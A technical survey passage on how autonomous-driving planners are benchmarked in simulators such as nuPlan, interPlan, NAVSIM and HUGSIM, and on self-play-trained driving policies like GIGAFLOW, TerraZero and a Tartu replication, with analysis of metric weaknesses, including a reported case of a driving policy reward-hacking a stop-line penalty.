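CaRL and its competitors earned their Val14 scores in scenes taken from recordings of real traffic. These recordings capture real roads and the decisions and mistakes people usually make on them. But they contain hardly any crashes, and they show how people reacted to the car that made the recording, which may have driven quite differently from the policy under test.

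### From a recording to a test

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) explains how nuPlan turns a recording into a 15-second test. The simulator copies the road map and the position, heading and speed of every object from the recording. It puts the ego vehicle where the recording car was, and the planner drives it from there. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements (log replay) or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's speed based on the car ahead.

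NuPlan then gives the scene a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, multiplied by penalties. An at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic or making no progress usually reduces the score to zero. Val14 has 1,118 such scenes, up to 100 for each of 14 types.

The simulator includes only what the recording car's sensors detected. If the planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it, because the recording car had not yet come close enough to detect them.

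### Distance from the human's path

The cheapest way to use a recording is to compare the planned path with the human's. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned position $\hat p_i$ and the recorded position $p_i$ at the same $n$ moments:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat p_i - p_i \rVert$$

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. A planner that stays in its lane at 70 km/h falls 8.33 metres further behind every second. Measured every half second for four seconds, its average error is $8.33 \times 2.25 = 18.75$ metres. A planner that keeps up its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of only 0.90 metres, so by this measure leaving the road is about 20 times better than driving more slowly.

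Dauner and colleagues found the same conflict in nuPlan. When they cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, 86, but its closed-loop scores were 50 and 54. It is a small network that receives the centerline of its lane and its own recent motion, but no information about other cars.

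"Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning" showed that a planner can double its open-loop score without driving any differently. NuPlan's vehicle controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. PDM-Hybrid takes the path of a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and applies learned corrections only to the part beyond two seconds. Its open-loop score is 84, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, but the car makes the same movements. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, whose ranking averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

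Counting collisions along the planned path is also unreliable in open-loop evaluation. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared a textbook planner with the learned planner of UniAD, a model that drives from camera images. The textbook planner collided more often when the collision check used a coarse box around the car (0.75% compared with 0.28%), but less often when it used the car's true outline (0.14% compared with 0.53%). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was stationary and the coarse box was in the wrong place.

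### Realistic scenes that are easy

PDM-Closed performs much better in closed-loop evaluation. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that follows the route, then predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It generates 15 proposals by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along each of three paths, one in the middle of the lane and one a metre to either side. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, including the errors the vehicle's controller will make, and picks the one with the highest score. If that proposal would cause a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

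On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with IDM traffic. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the comparison, scored 73 and 72. IDM, a formula from 2000, did better than PlanCNN when used as the planner, scoring 76 and 77.

PDM-Closed picks its proposals with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score, which probably helps. It can't be the main reason for the result, because Look's best textbook planner on nuPlan scored 90.0 and 90.4 using its own cost function. However, he tuned that planner's settings against nuPlan's score on 84 training scenes.

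A more likely explanation is that Val14 seldom requires more than following a lane at a sensible speed. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its crude predictions of other drivers lower its score only slightly. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* reports that giving PDM-Closed the other cars' actual future movements raised its score with replayed traffic only from 92.84 to 93.80. Most real driving is easy, so a realistic scene can be easy too.

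### The failures that remain on Val14

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) examines the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 13 of them, the ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle, and in 7 an object appeared out of nowhere. In another 8, IDM cars drove recklessly, for example by running a red light. The other 23 scenes involved basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line (13), collisions with replayed pedestrians (6) and collisions with IDM cars that ignored a merging lane (4). None required the planner to negotiate a lane change.

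*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a stronger planner. The planner runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with added rules. It rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds and carries out the better of those that remain. At-fault collisions fell from 25 for each planner alone to 16. According to the paper, no planner could have avoided 10 of the 16, because the ego vehicle started in or just before a collision or the recording contained objects that weren't there.

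The comparison includes several recent learned planners, among them GIGAFLOW, whose self-play training used no nuPlan data. "Log replay" here means that the ego vehicle repeats the path the human drove.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, IDM traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | recording | 93.5 | 80.3 | 14.8 |
| IDM | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
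| DiffusionPlanner | learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | learned with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | learned with rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Learned planners have closed most of the gap since 2023, and GIGAFLOW scores higher than PDM-Closed in IDM traffic. But the differences between the best results are now too small to mean much. Mosaic leads GIGAFLOW by 0.4 points, and a single scene that goes from 100 to 0 lowers the overall score by 0.09 points, so four or five scenes could account for the lead. The 10 unavoidable collisions alone lower the score by 0.9 points.

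Repeating an experiment can change a score by more than two points. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports a Val14 score of 90.43 for its Flow Planner, but *GRID-Planner* (2026) ran the official code and obtained 88.21.

### Scenarios added by hand

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan as a harder version of nuPlan. They took real nuPlan scenes and added parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles or pedestrians who step into the road as the ego vehicle approaches. In other scenes they moved the goal to a different lane and filled the road with traffic. Some of these cars are ordinary IDM cars, which brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others are assertive and react only once it has merged completely. The benchmark has 80 scenes, 10 for each of eight types.

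PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42, still the highest of the eight existing planners tested. It scored 0 at accident sites because it stopped behind the wreck and waited. It also did worse than plain IDM when pedestrians stepped out (48 compared with 66) because it evaluates its speed over only the next two seconds.

The results from the 30 lane-change scenes need care. The scores below are averages over light, medium and heavy traffic.

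| Planner | Lane-change score | Reached the goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM | 61 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 54 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP (learned) | 37 | 33% | 93% |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 28 | 40% | 43% |
| GameFormer (learned) | 14 | 30% | 87% |

The two planners that never change lanes have the highest scores on InterPlan. A planner loses part of its score if it fails to reach the goal lane, and all of it if it collides. InterPlan contains situations that recordings lack, but its total score still favours a planner that doesn't attempt them.

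Scores from different papers on interPlan are also hard to compare. DiffusionPlanner scores 24.71 in the results of Le Large and colleagues and in *ExecDiffuser* (2026), but 52.90 in *GRID-Planner* and the Flow Planner paper. *ExecDiffuser*'s own planner scores 38.35. The papers may have used different versions of the test, since *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes the official scores for InterPlan and InterPlan10. Flow Planner's published score of 61.82 is therefore no evidence that it drives better than Mosaic, which scores 54.10.

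Nobody knows how often an ordinary driver meets situations like those in hand-made scenes, such as interPlan's accident sites, so we also cannot convert a score of 54 into crashes per kilometre.

### How far a car must drive without a death

To measure a crash rate directly, a car has to drive a representative sample of roads for long enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long that is, starting from a rate for human drivers in the United States of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse, this probability has to fall to 5%:

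$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires covering the distance without a death. To have an even chance, its death rate would have to be less than a quarter of the human rate.

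Val14 contains about 4.7 hours of driving. If a planner completed all 1,118 scenes without a collision, this would show only, by the same calculation, that its collision rate is below $3.0/1118$, or 0.27% per scene, which is one collision every 93 minutes. That bound would apply only to Val14's mixture of scenes, which includes some types far more often than they occur on the road.

Simulators can cover 275 million miles, and GIGAFLOW's training covered several times that distance. But a crash rate measured in simulation is informative only if the simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes as often as real ones do, and most of the miles would still be uneventful.

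### Making dangerous moments more frequent

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, skip most of the uneventful driving. They use recordings to estimate how likely each manoeuvre is in each situation. A neural network then controls the surrounding cars and learns when to replace an ordinary manoeuvre with a dangerous one, such as a sharp cut-in.

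Ordinary reinforcement learning does poorly on this task because so few steps affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues call their method dense because it removes the uncritical steps from the training data and connects the critical ones.

A test in such traffic produces far too many crashes, so the researchers correct each one for how unlikely it was. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a run $x$ in natural traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

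$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{crash in run } i\}\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one of 10,000 natural runs and the ego vehicle crashes in 10% of those cut-ins, so the true rate is one crash in 100,000 runs. If the test includes a cut-in in half of all runs, 5% of the runs end in a crash. We weight each crash by the natural cut-in frequency divided by the test frequency, $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The estimate is then $0.05 \times 0.0002 = 0.00001$, which matches the true rate. Estimating this rate to within about 10% takes 1,900 test runs instead of 10 million natural runs.

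Feng and colleagues tested a real automated vehicle in simulated traffic on test tracks and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The correction is accurate only if $P$ is. If people cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error. The test traffic must also have some chance of producing every manoeuvre that could cause a crash. If pedestrians never step out from behind a van in the test traffic, the estimate omits those crashes. It also omits crashes if the researchers' measure of danger classifies a risky moment as uncritical and the moment is left unchanged in a way that rules out the crash. If a dangerous manoeuvre is rarer in the test traffic than in reality, the few crashes it causes get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

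### Scoring the realism of traffic

Researchers therefore need to know how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The realism scores for BehaviorBench's traffic came from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares each recording with 32 simulated runs on nine quantities. Four describe a vehicle's movement (speed, acceleration, and the same two for turning), three concern other objects (distance to the nearest one, time to collision, and actual collisions), and two concern the road (distance to its edge and whether the vehicle leaves it). The realism score is a weighted average of all nine. If a car braked in the recording, a model scores well on acceleration when the car brakes about as hard in 24 of the 32 runs, and badly when it does so in only one.

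Each scene has just one recording, in which a person drove the ego vehicle. If a policy stops suddenly when the road ahead is clear, the data do not show how the driver behind would have reacted, so the score can't measure whether a model predicts that reaction correctly.

A model can even match the recordings perfectly without reacting to the ego vehicle. Suppose that when a traffic light turns yellow, two cars in a row either both stop or both drive on, each half the time. A model that samples one outcome for both cars reproduces these statistics exactly. But if a policy takes over the front car and stops, the rear car still drives on half the time and hits the ego vehicle.

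Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues observed almost this failure in the traffic model TrafficBots V1.5 (*Beyond Simulation*, 2025). They simulated 4,393 scenes twice, once with the model driving every car and once with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path. They counted the scenes in which realism was more than 0.05 lower when the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes that became less realistic |
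|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots but twice as many failures. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's low failure rate to its training, in which it predicted the next movement from recorded traffic and never controlled the whole scene. They obtained a similar effect in TrafficBots by having a random 10% of road users follow their recorded movements during training, which reduced failures from 16.7% to 7.2% and hardly changed the realism score (0.655).

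In this experiment, the ego vehicle only did what a person had done in that scene, so SMART's result doesn't show how its cars would react to a policy that drives in a way no person would.

The same limit applies to *nuPlan-R*, which replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned model for the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle and replays the recorded motion of the rest. Its times to collision have a divergence of 0.015 from those in the recordings, compared with 0.062 for IDM, where 0 would be a perfect match. *nuPlan-R* reports that this traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners in complex scenes. Greater realism may explain this result, but agreement with recordings cannot establish how traffic should respond to a planner that departs from them.

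### Camera images rebuilt from recordings

A policy that drives from cameras needs new images once it leaves the recorded path. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving data, mostly avoids needing them. The policy receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path. NAVSIM then simulates a few seconds of driving along that path, without letting the policy replan, and scores safety, comfort and progress. In the example with the human driving at 100 km/h, a simplified version of this score gives 0.70 for slowing down and 0 for swerving off the road.

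This evaluation takes little enough compute for large competitions. According to KE:SAI, 143 teams entered the first NAVSIM challenge in 2024. But because the policy plans only once, the evaluation does not measure how well it handles its own errors.

A later version of NAVSIM tests recovery by rendering extra images before the evaluation, for positions, headings and speeds that differ from those in the recording. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, soft-edged blobs to the recorded images so that a computer can draw the scene from a new viewpoint. The benchmark gives more weight to viewpoints the policy is likely to reach. This version also has background traffic that reacts (OpenDriveLab, 2025).

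HUGSIM uses the same rendering technique in a full closed loop, with new images at every step, and adds cars to the reconstructed streets. Look used it to test whether UniAD crashes because it misperceives the road or because it plans badly. He kept UniAD's perception and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. Nine of them beat the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route, so those crashes were avoidable without better perception. It improved on UniAD's planner most with standing and oncoming cars, and not at all with cars that steered at the ego vehicle.

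The best planner on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 with replayed traffic, below the 90.0 of a simpler planner that samples paths around the map's route. On HUGSIM, without a map, the closest equivalent of that simpler planner scored 34.9. *Look* tuned the planners separately for nuPlan but did not tune them for HUGSIM, so the noisier input may not be the only cause of the change in ranking.

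AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, also runs in a closed loop and renders new images at every step. NVIDIA released it with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes and invites teams to compare their policies in it through the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026).

The challenge has two tracks, one based on 1,700 hours of NVIDIA recordings and the other on the 120 hours of nuPlan for which sensor data are public. Policies must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, a constraint that NAVSIM lacks. The organisers run each policy themselves on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries, and every team gets the same number of attempts. KE:SAI, which organises the challenge with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, announced these rules in September 2026. The announcement included no results.

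The evidence that AlpaSim predicts real driving comes from its developer, NVIDIA, which reports that adding simulated drives to a real-world evaluation reduced the variance of important measurements by up to 83%. An 83% reduction is equivalent to collecting about six times as many real drives. It would cut the 275 million miles to about 47 million if it applied to deaths, but NVIDIA does not claim that it does.

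## Policies trained in simple simulators that work in harder ones

A policy can do well in tests that use recorded drivers and reconstructed streets for realism without having trained with either. GIGAFLOW scored slightly higher than PDM-Closed on Val14 in IDM traffic, though it never trained on any human driving. Its training simulator has no cameras and represents vehicles as rectangles moving over a road made of four-sided tiles.

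In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested a single policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training (zero-shot). They report that it beat the best specialised planner in all three. Several teams have since tried to repeat the result, and at least one got much worse results.

### The world GIGAFLOW trained in

The GIGAFLOW simulator has eight maps with 136 km of lanes, all variants of CARLA's artificial towns. It stretches, skews or mirrors the maps, places up to 150 road users at random positions and gives each one a destination, often with waypoints. It has no scripted events or recorded drivers, and its obstacles are stationary vehicles. It detects collisions but does not calculate the impact, and it uses the same equations of motion for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

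The simulator includes most of what makes traffic harder than a gridworld. Positions and speeds are continuous, and random noise affects the vehicles' motion and observations. Each policy receives the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations or accelerations. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.

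One network with about six million parameters drives every road user, so variety among them has to come from its inputs. Vehicles are 0.8 to 7 metres long and 0.8 to 3 metres wide. Their response to throttle and steering varies by a factor of 0.8 to 1.25, and their top speed ranges from about 13 to 30 m/s. Random reward weights also produce some drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against traffic. Each vehicle receives only its own weights, so it cannot predict whether an approaching car will stop.

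GIGAFLOW trains on 1.6 billion km of driving, which is just over a trillion steps, or 9,500 years. Eight GPUs can do this for less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run. Most of this driving is uneventful, so training discards up to 80% of the steps and keeps those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

Some skills appeared only late in the run. In one diagnostic test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After $10^8$ steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After $5 \times 10^9$, they could merge, but those in the far lane usually failed. All of them got through reliably only after $10^{11}$. Learning to merge three streams of traffic at a junction without lights took $10^{12}$ steps. Someone who had stopped training at a billion steps, already long by the standards of most earlier work, would have concluded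 that self-play does not teach merging.

### GIGAFLOW's scores and failures

GIGAFLOW averaged driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. It scored 93.8 on Val14 with IDM traffic, 1.7 points above PDM-Closed. In Waymax, it scored 99.2% on a combined measure that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised themselves. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores at most 99.1% on the same measure.

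In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers judged nine unavoidable because the scene started in an invalid state or an object appeared inside the car. They attributed four others to pedestrians who could not react and two to other cars running red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five of them avoidable and the policy's fault.

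Their case is weaker for CARLA. They attribute "the vast majority" of violations across the benchmarks to limitations of the tests, but the three causes they quantify for CARLA add up to 69%: gridlock among CARLA's own cars (33%), pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road (20%), and imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights (16%). The developers are also not ideal judges of which of their own planner's crashes count, although they published videos of every crash.

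The three zero-shot tests also differed in how much was new to the policy. GIGAFLOW trained its policy on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, so in CARLA the traffic and vehicle model were new but the kinds of road were fairly familiar. The roads in nuPlan and Waymax come from real cities and were new to the policy. Both also contain labelling errors and missing traffic-light states that the training simulator did not imitate in detail. In all three simulators, the policy received objects and road geometry directly, so it never had to recognise anything in a camera image.

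GIGAFLOW's most often quoted result is that it drives 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But GIGAFLOW's figure comes from its own simulator, with less noise than in training and with every road user a copy of the same policy, set to prioritise safety. In BehaviorBench, a much smaller self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions in IDM traffic as among copies of itself. GIGAFLOW's benchmark scores are better evidence because software written by others controls the other cars.

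### Three later systems

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) objected that GIGAFLOW's world has no roadworks, crash sites, cars parked at the kerb or jaywalkers, the kinds of situation interPlan tests. Their simulator adds all of these to maps from the Waymo dataset, nuPlan's four cities and five CARLA towns, using the road geometry but none of the recorded movements. Lorries have their own motion model with tyre forces, and rule-based road users share the streets with copies of the policy.

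Wu and colleagues report that a single TerraZero policy came first on both Val14 and interPlan, which to their knowledge no fully learned policy had done before. Val14 tests whether the policy can handle nuPlan's traffic, but it may not test the policy on unfamiliar roads, since nuPlan's maps are among TerraZero's sources. They also report zero-shot transfer between cities and datasets, including to places where people drive on the left.

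Wu and colleagues' TerraZero runs at 2.8 million agent steps per second on eight GPUs. GIGAFLOW's published rate of 4.4 billion steps per hour works out to 1.2 million per second, so TerraZero is roughly twice as fast, before allowing for different hardware. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 530,000 steps per second, which would make TerraZero more than five times as fast.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, is further from a zero-shot result because its teacher policy, DriveRL, is trained on scenes built from recordings in nuPlan, the benchmark it is also tested on. The training uses reinforcement learning, with up to 196,608 scenes running in parallel on 96 GPUs. The surrounding cars mostly follow an approximation of IDM, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. DriveRL averages 93.0 on three nuPlan test sets, with replayed and reactive traffic weighted equally. A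 short search at test time, which replaces the policy's first choice only when another action looks clearly better, raises this to 93.6.

That is a strong score, but DriveRL was trained on recordings from the same dataset it was tested on, in nearly the same kind of traffic. The result therefore resembles CaRL's nuPlan result more than GIGAFLOW's. DriveRL also beat the replayed human drive on all three test sets, but that drive is a weak baseline in IDM traffic because it cannot react to other vehicles.

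The DriveZero system also includes a camera-based planner that learned by copying DriveRL's trajectories instead of the human driver's. It scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, where the human driver scores 94.8, and 46.6 on HUGSIM, the closed-loop benchmark with reconstructed streets. Of these results, the paper describes only the HUGSIM one as zero-shot.

OpenGigaflow is the closest repetition of the original experiment. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained policies entirely on CARLA maps, using one GPU, whereas GIGAFLOW needed eight. They say their results match those of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero, although they also describe them more cautiously as near the state of the art. The simulator reaches 10.5 million steps per second on eight GPUs.

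OpenGigaflow is not a fully independent replication of GIGAFLOW, because Eugene Vinitsky worked on both. The team has released the simulator, training code and trained policies, so anyone can check the claim. Charraut and colleagues say that earlier open-source work, including that of Distelzweig and colleagues, lacked the scale and several features needed for this kind of generalisation. If they are right, BehaviorBench's poor results in unfamiliar traffic come from too little training and the wrong kind of training, rather than from self-play itself.

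| System | Training roads | Training traffic | Overlap with the nuPlan tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | distorted CARLA maps | copies of the policy | none |
| TerraZero | maps from Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA | copies and rule-based road users | possibly the roads |
| DriveRL | scenes from nuPlan recordings | mostly IDM, replayed pedestrians | same dataset, similar traffic |
| OpenGigaflow | CARLA maps | copies of the policy | none |

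### A policy trained on the streets of Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia followed much of GIGAFLOW's method and got a far worse result. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two policies in a modified version of PufferDrive, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each run takes place in a 200 by 200 metre square with 32 vehicles, plus parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. As in GIGAFLOW, every vehicle draws its own reward weights.

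One policy uses a Deep Sets network, which processes each object separately and then combines the results, while the other uses a Transformer, which can relate every object to every other. Both have roughly 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW's, and each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. The Transformer runs more slowly, so it trained on much less driving in that time.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
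|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0: driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0: route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| CARLA LAV routes: driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA LAV routes: route completed | 52% | 80% | 99% |
| CARLA Longest6: driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| CARLA Longest6: route completed | 36% | 67% | 99% |
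| Waymax: scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax: combined score | 93.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |

The Transformer lost many points in CARLA for red-light violations. The researchers watched 110 of these violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in the rules. In training, a car is penalised if it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

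The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line in the training simulator covers only the lane leading into the junction, so the policy had learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. The researchers could not explain why GIGAFLOW hardly ever ran red lights, since as far as they know it modelled lights and penalties in much the same way.

The stop-sign failures also came from the reward. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in the city, so the researchers did not penalize crossing either kind of sign. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they inspected, the policy had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous, because the policy drove on when it should have yielded.

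Different rules can't explain the whole gap, because even with no violations, the Transformer's driving scores could not have exceeded its route completion of 84%, 80% and 67%. It took a wrong turn in many runs, often when stopped cars blocked the way to its next waypoint. It also got stuck in tight bends, which the researchers suspect were unlike any in Tartu. GIGAFLOW had the advantage of training on CARLA's maps.

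Other blockages happened because the policy relied on the other driver to back up or squeeze past, which CARLA's cars do not do. The policy would pull out to pass a car while another was approaching, and it and the oncoming car would brake in time, but then neither would move. Of the 15 collisions with vehicles, two happened because the policy did not yield at a four-way stop and three because it was using the oncoming lane to pass another vehicle. Overall, the Transformer's collision rates in CARLA were similar to GIGAFLOW's.

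The policy collided five times as often in Waymax as in GIGAFLOW. Among the 56 Waymax failures the researchers inspected, the most common cause (20%) was a vehicle appearing in front of or inside the ego vehicle, which no policy can do much about. In another 18%, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it, and in 14% it failed to stop for a car that braked ahead or to the side.

The researchers also built scenes on the Tartu map to test which traffic rules the policy had learned. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases. In 63 scenes, two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout, one of them from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road, where a human driver would expect to have priority, gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had developed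 their own convention for who goes first, as in the narrow-road example, and it barely depended on the markings.

The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, and passed behind them in 71% and in front of them in 15%.

The Tartu researchers propose larger models, longer training and explicit rewards for the missing rules, with human driving data for rules that are hard to write down. Their experiment can't show which of these matters most, because its map, network, reward and amount of training all differed from GIGAFLOW's.

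### Varying what the simulator gets wrong

At first, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers then multiplied every steering and acceleration command during training by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, fixed for each vehicle and hidden from the policy. This change allowed some transfer, and the policies could drive in CARLA.

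This is domain randomisation. Every simulator gets some quantities wrong, and a policy that always trains with the same wrong value can come to depend on it. If $\xi$ stands for the uncertain quantities and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when they take particular values, training looks for the policy with the best average over many versions of the simulator:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\bigl[J_\xi(\pi)\bigr]$$

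Suppose a car is a distance $e$ from the middle of its lane, the policy commands a correction of $ke$, and the car actually moves back by $gke$, where $g$ is the steering gain. After one step the error is

$$e' = (1 - gk)\,e$$

Suppose a policy steers a car toward the center of its lane, and each step multiplies the car's error by $1 - gk$, where $g$ is the simulator's steering gain and $k$ is the correction strength the policy learns. If $g$ is always 1 in training, the best choice is $k = 1$, which removes the error in one step. When $g$ is 2.2, the same policy overshoots, and each overshoot is 20% larger than the last. If training instead draws $g$ uniformly between 0.5 and 2, $k = 5/7$ (about 0.71) minimizes the average squared error. With a gain of 2.2, this policy still overshoots, but each error is only 57% as large as the last, so the car settles in its lane.

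The more robust policy is worse in the original simulator, where it leaves 29% of the error after one step. Its errors grow too if the gain is above 2.8. The designer therefore has to choose a range that covers, or nearly covers, the harder simulator without making the policy needlessly cautious.

GIGAFLOW varies similar quantities but gives the policy each vehicle's values as input. In the example, such a policy could set $k = 1/g$ and correct the error at once for any gain in its training range. In a new simulator, someone has to supply the right value of $g$. If $g$ is hidden, as in the Tartu researchers' work, the policy must either learn behaviour that works for all values or, if its network has a memory, infer the value from how the car responds.

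The same idea can replace a model that would be tedious to build. Real traffic lights follow many different timing plans, and some are faulty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each light random durations of green, yellow and red instead of trying to reproduce this behaviour. With no fixed plan to memorise, a policy has to respond to the light's current state.

*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest direct comparison of training with and without noise, and it uses physical cars. The study used the traffic framework Flow to train two policies for automated vehicles leading a group of cars onto a roundabout, one with noise added to its observations and actions and one without. In simulation, both learned to slow down so that traffic could merge smoothly.

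The researchers then ran both policies, without adjustment, on small cars in a 1:25 scale model of a city. The policy trained without noise crashed and only occasionally held back to let other cars merge. The policy trained with noise consistently held back and had no collisions. The experiment covers one manoeuvre in one model city, but the two policies differed only in the noise, whereas GIGAFLOW and the Tartu policies differ in more than one way.

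Randomisation helps only with quantities the designer thinks to vary. The Tartu policies trained with penalties of many sizes for crossing a red stop line, but the line ended at the edge of the lane in every version of the simulator, and varying the penalty did not narrow the gap.

### Which ingredients matter

All the successful policies in this section trained in closed loop, on large amounts of simulated driving with varied traffic or vehicles. All received objects and road geometry instead of images, except DriveZero's camera planner, which learned from a teacher that received objects and road geometry. Experiments have isolated the effects of only some of these factors.

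The amount of training is one factor. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested versions of the same policy saved after $10^{10}$, $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ steps, with everything else unchanged, and its benchmark performance improved until it overtook the specialised planners and levelled off. But more driving does not help every policy equally. The Tartu Transformer had half as many collisions in Waymax as the Deep Sets network, with less than a tenth of the experience. In BehaviorBench, collision rates in IDM traffic did not improve steadily over 317 years of driving, about 3% of what GIGAFLOW received.

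Cornelisse and colleagues provide the best evidence on variety. They compared training on five different numbers of scenes, from 10 to 50,000, again without human data and in the interactive Waymo scenes with IDM traffic.

| Scenes in training | At-fault collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 57.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 87.6% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 89.3% |

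Most of the improvement came before 1,000 scenes, and the difference in collisions between the last two rows is small enough to be noise. Human data did not make up for a lack of scenes. With 100 scenes, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while using 1,000 scenes with no human data reduced them to 5.8%.

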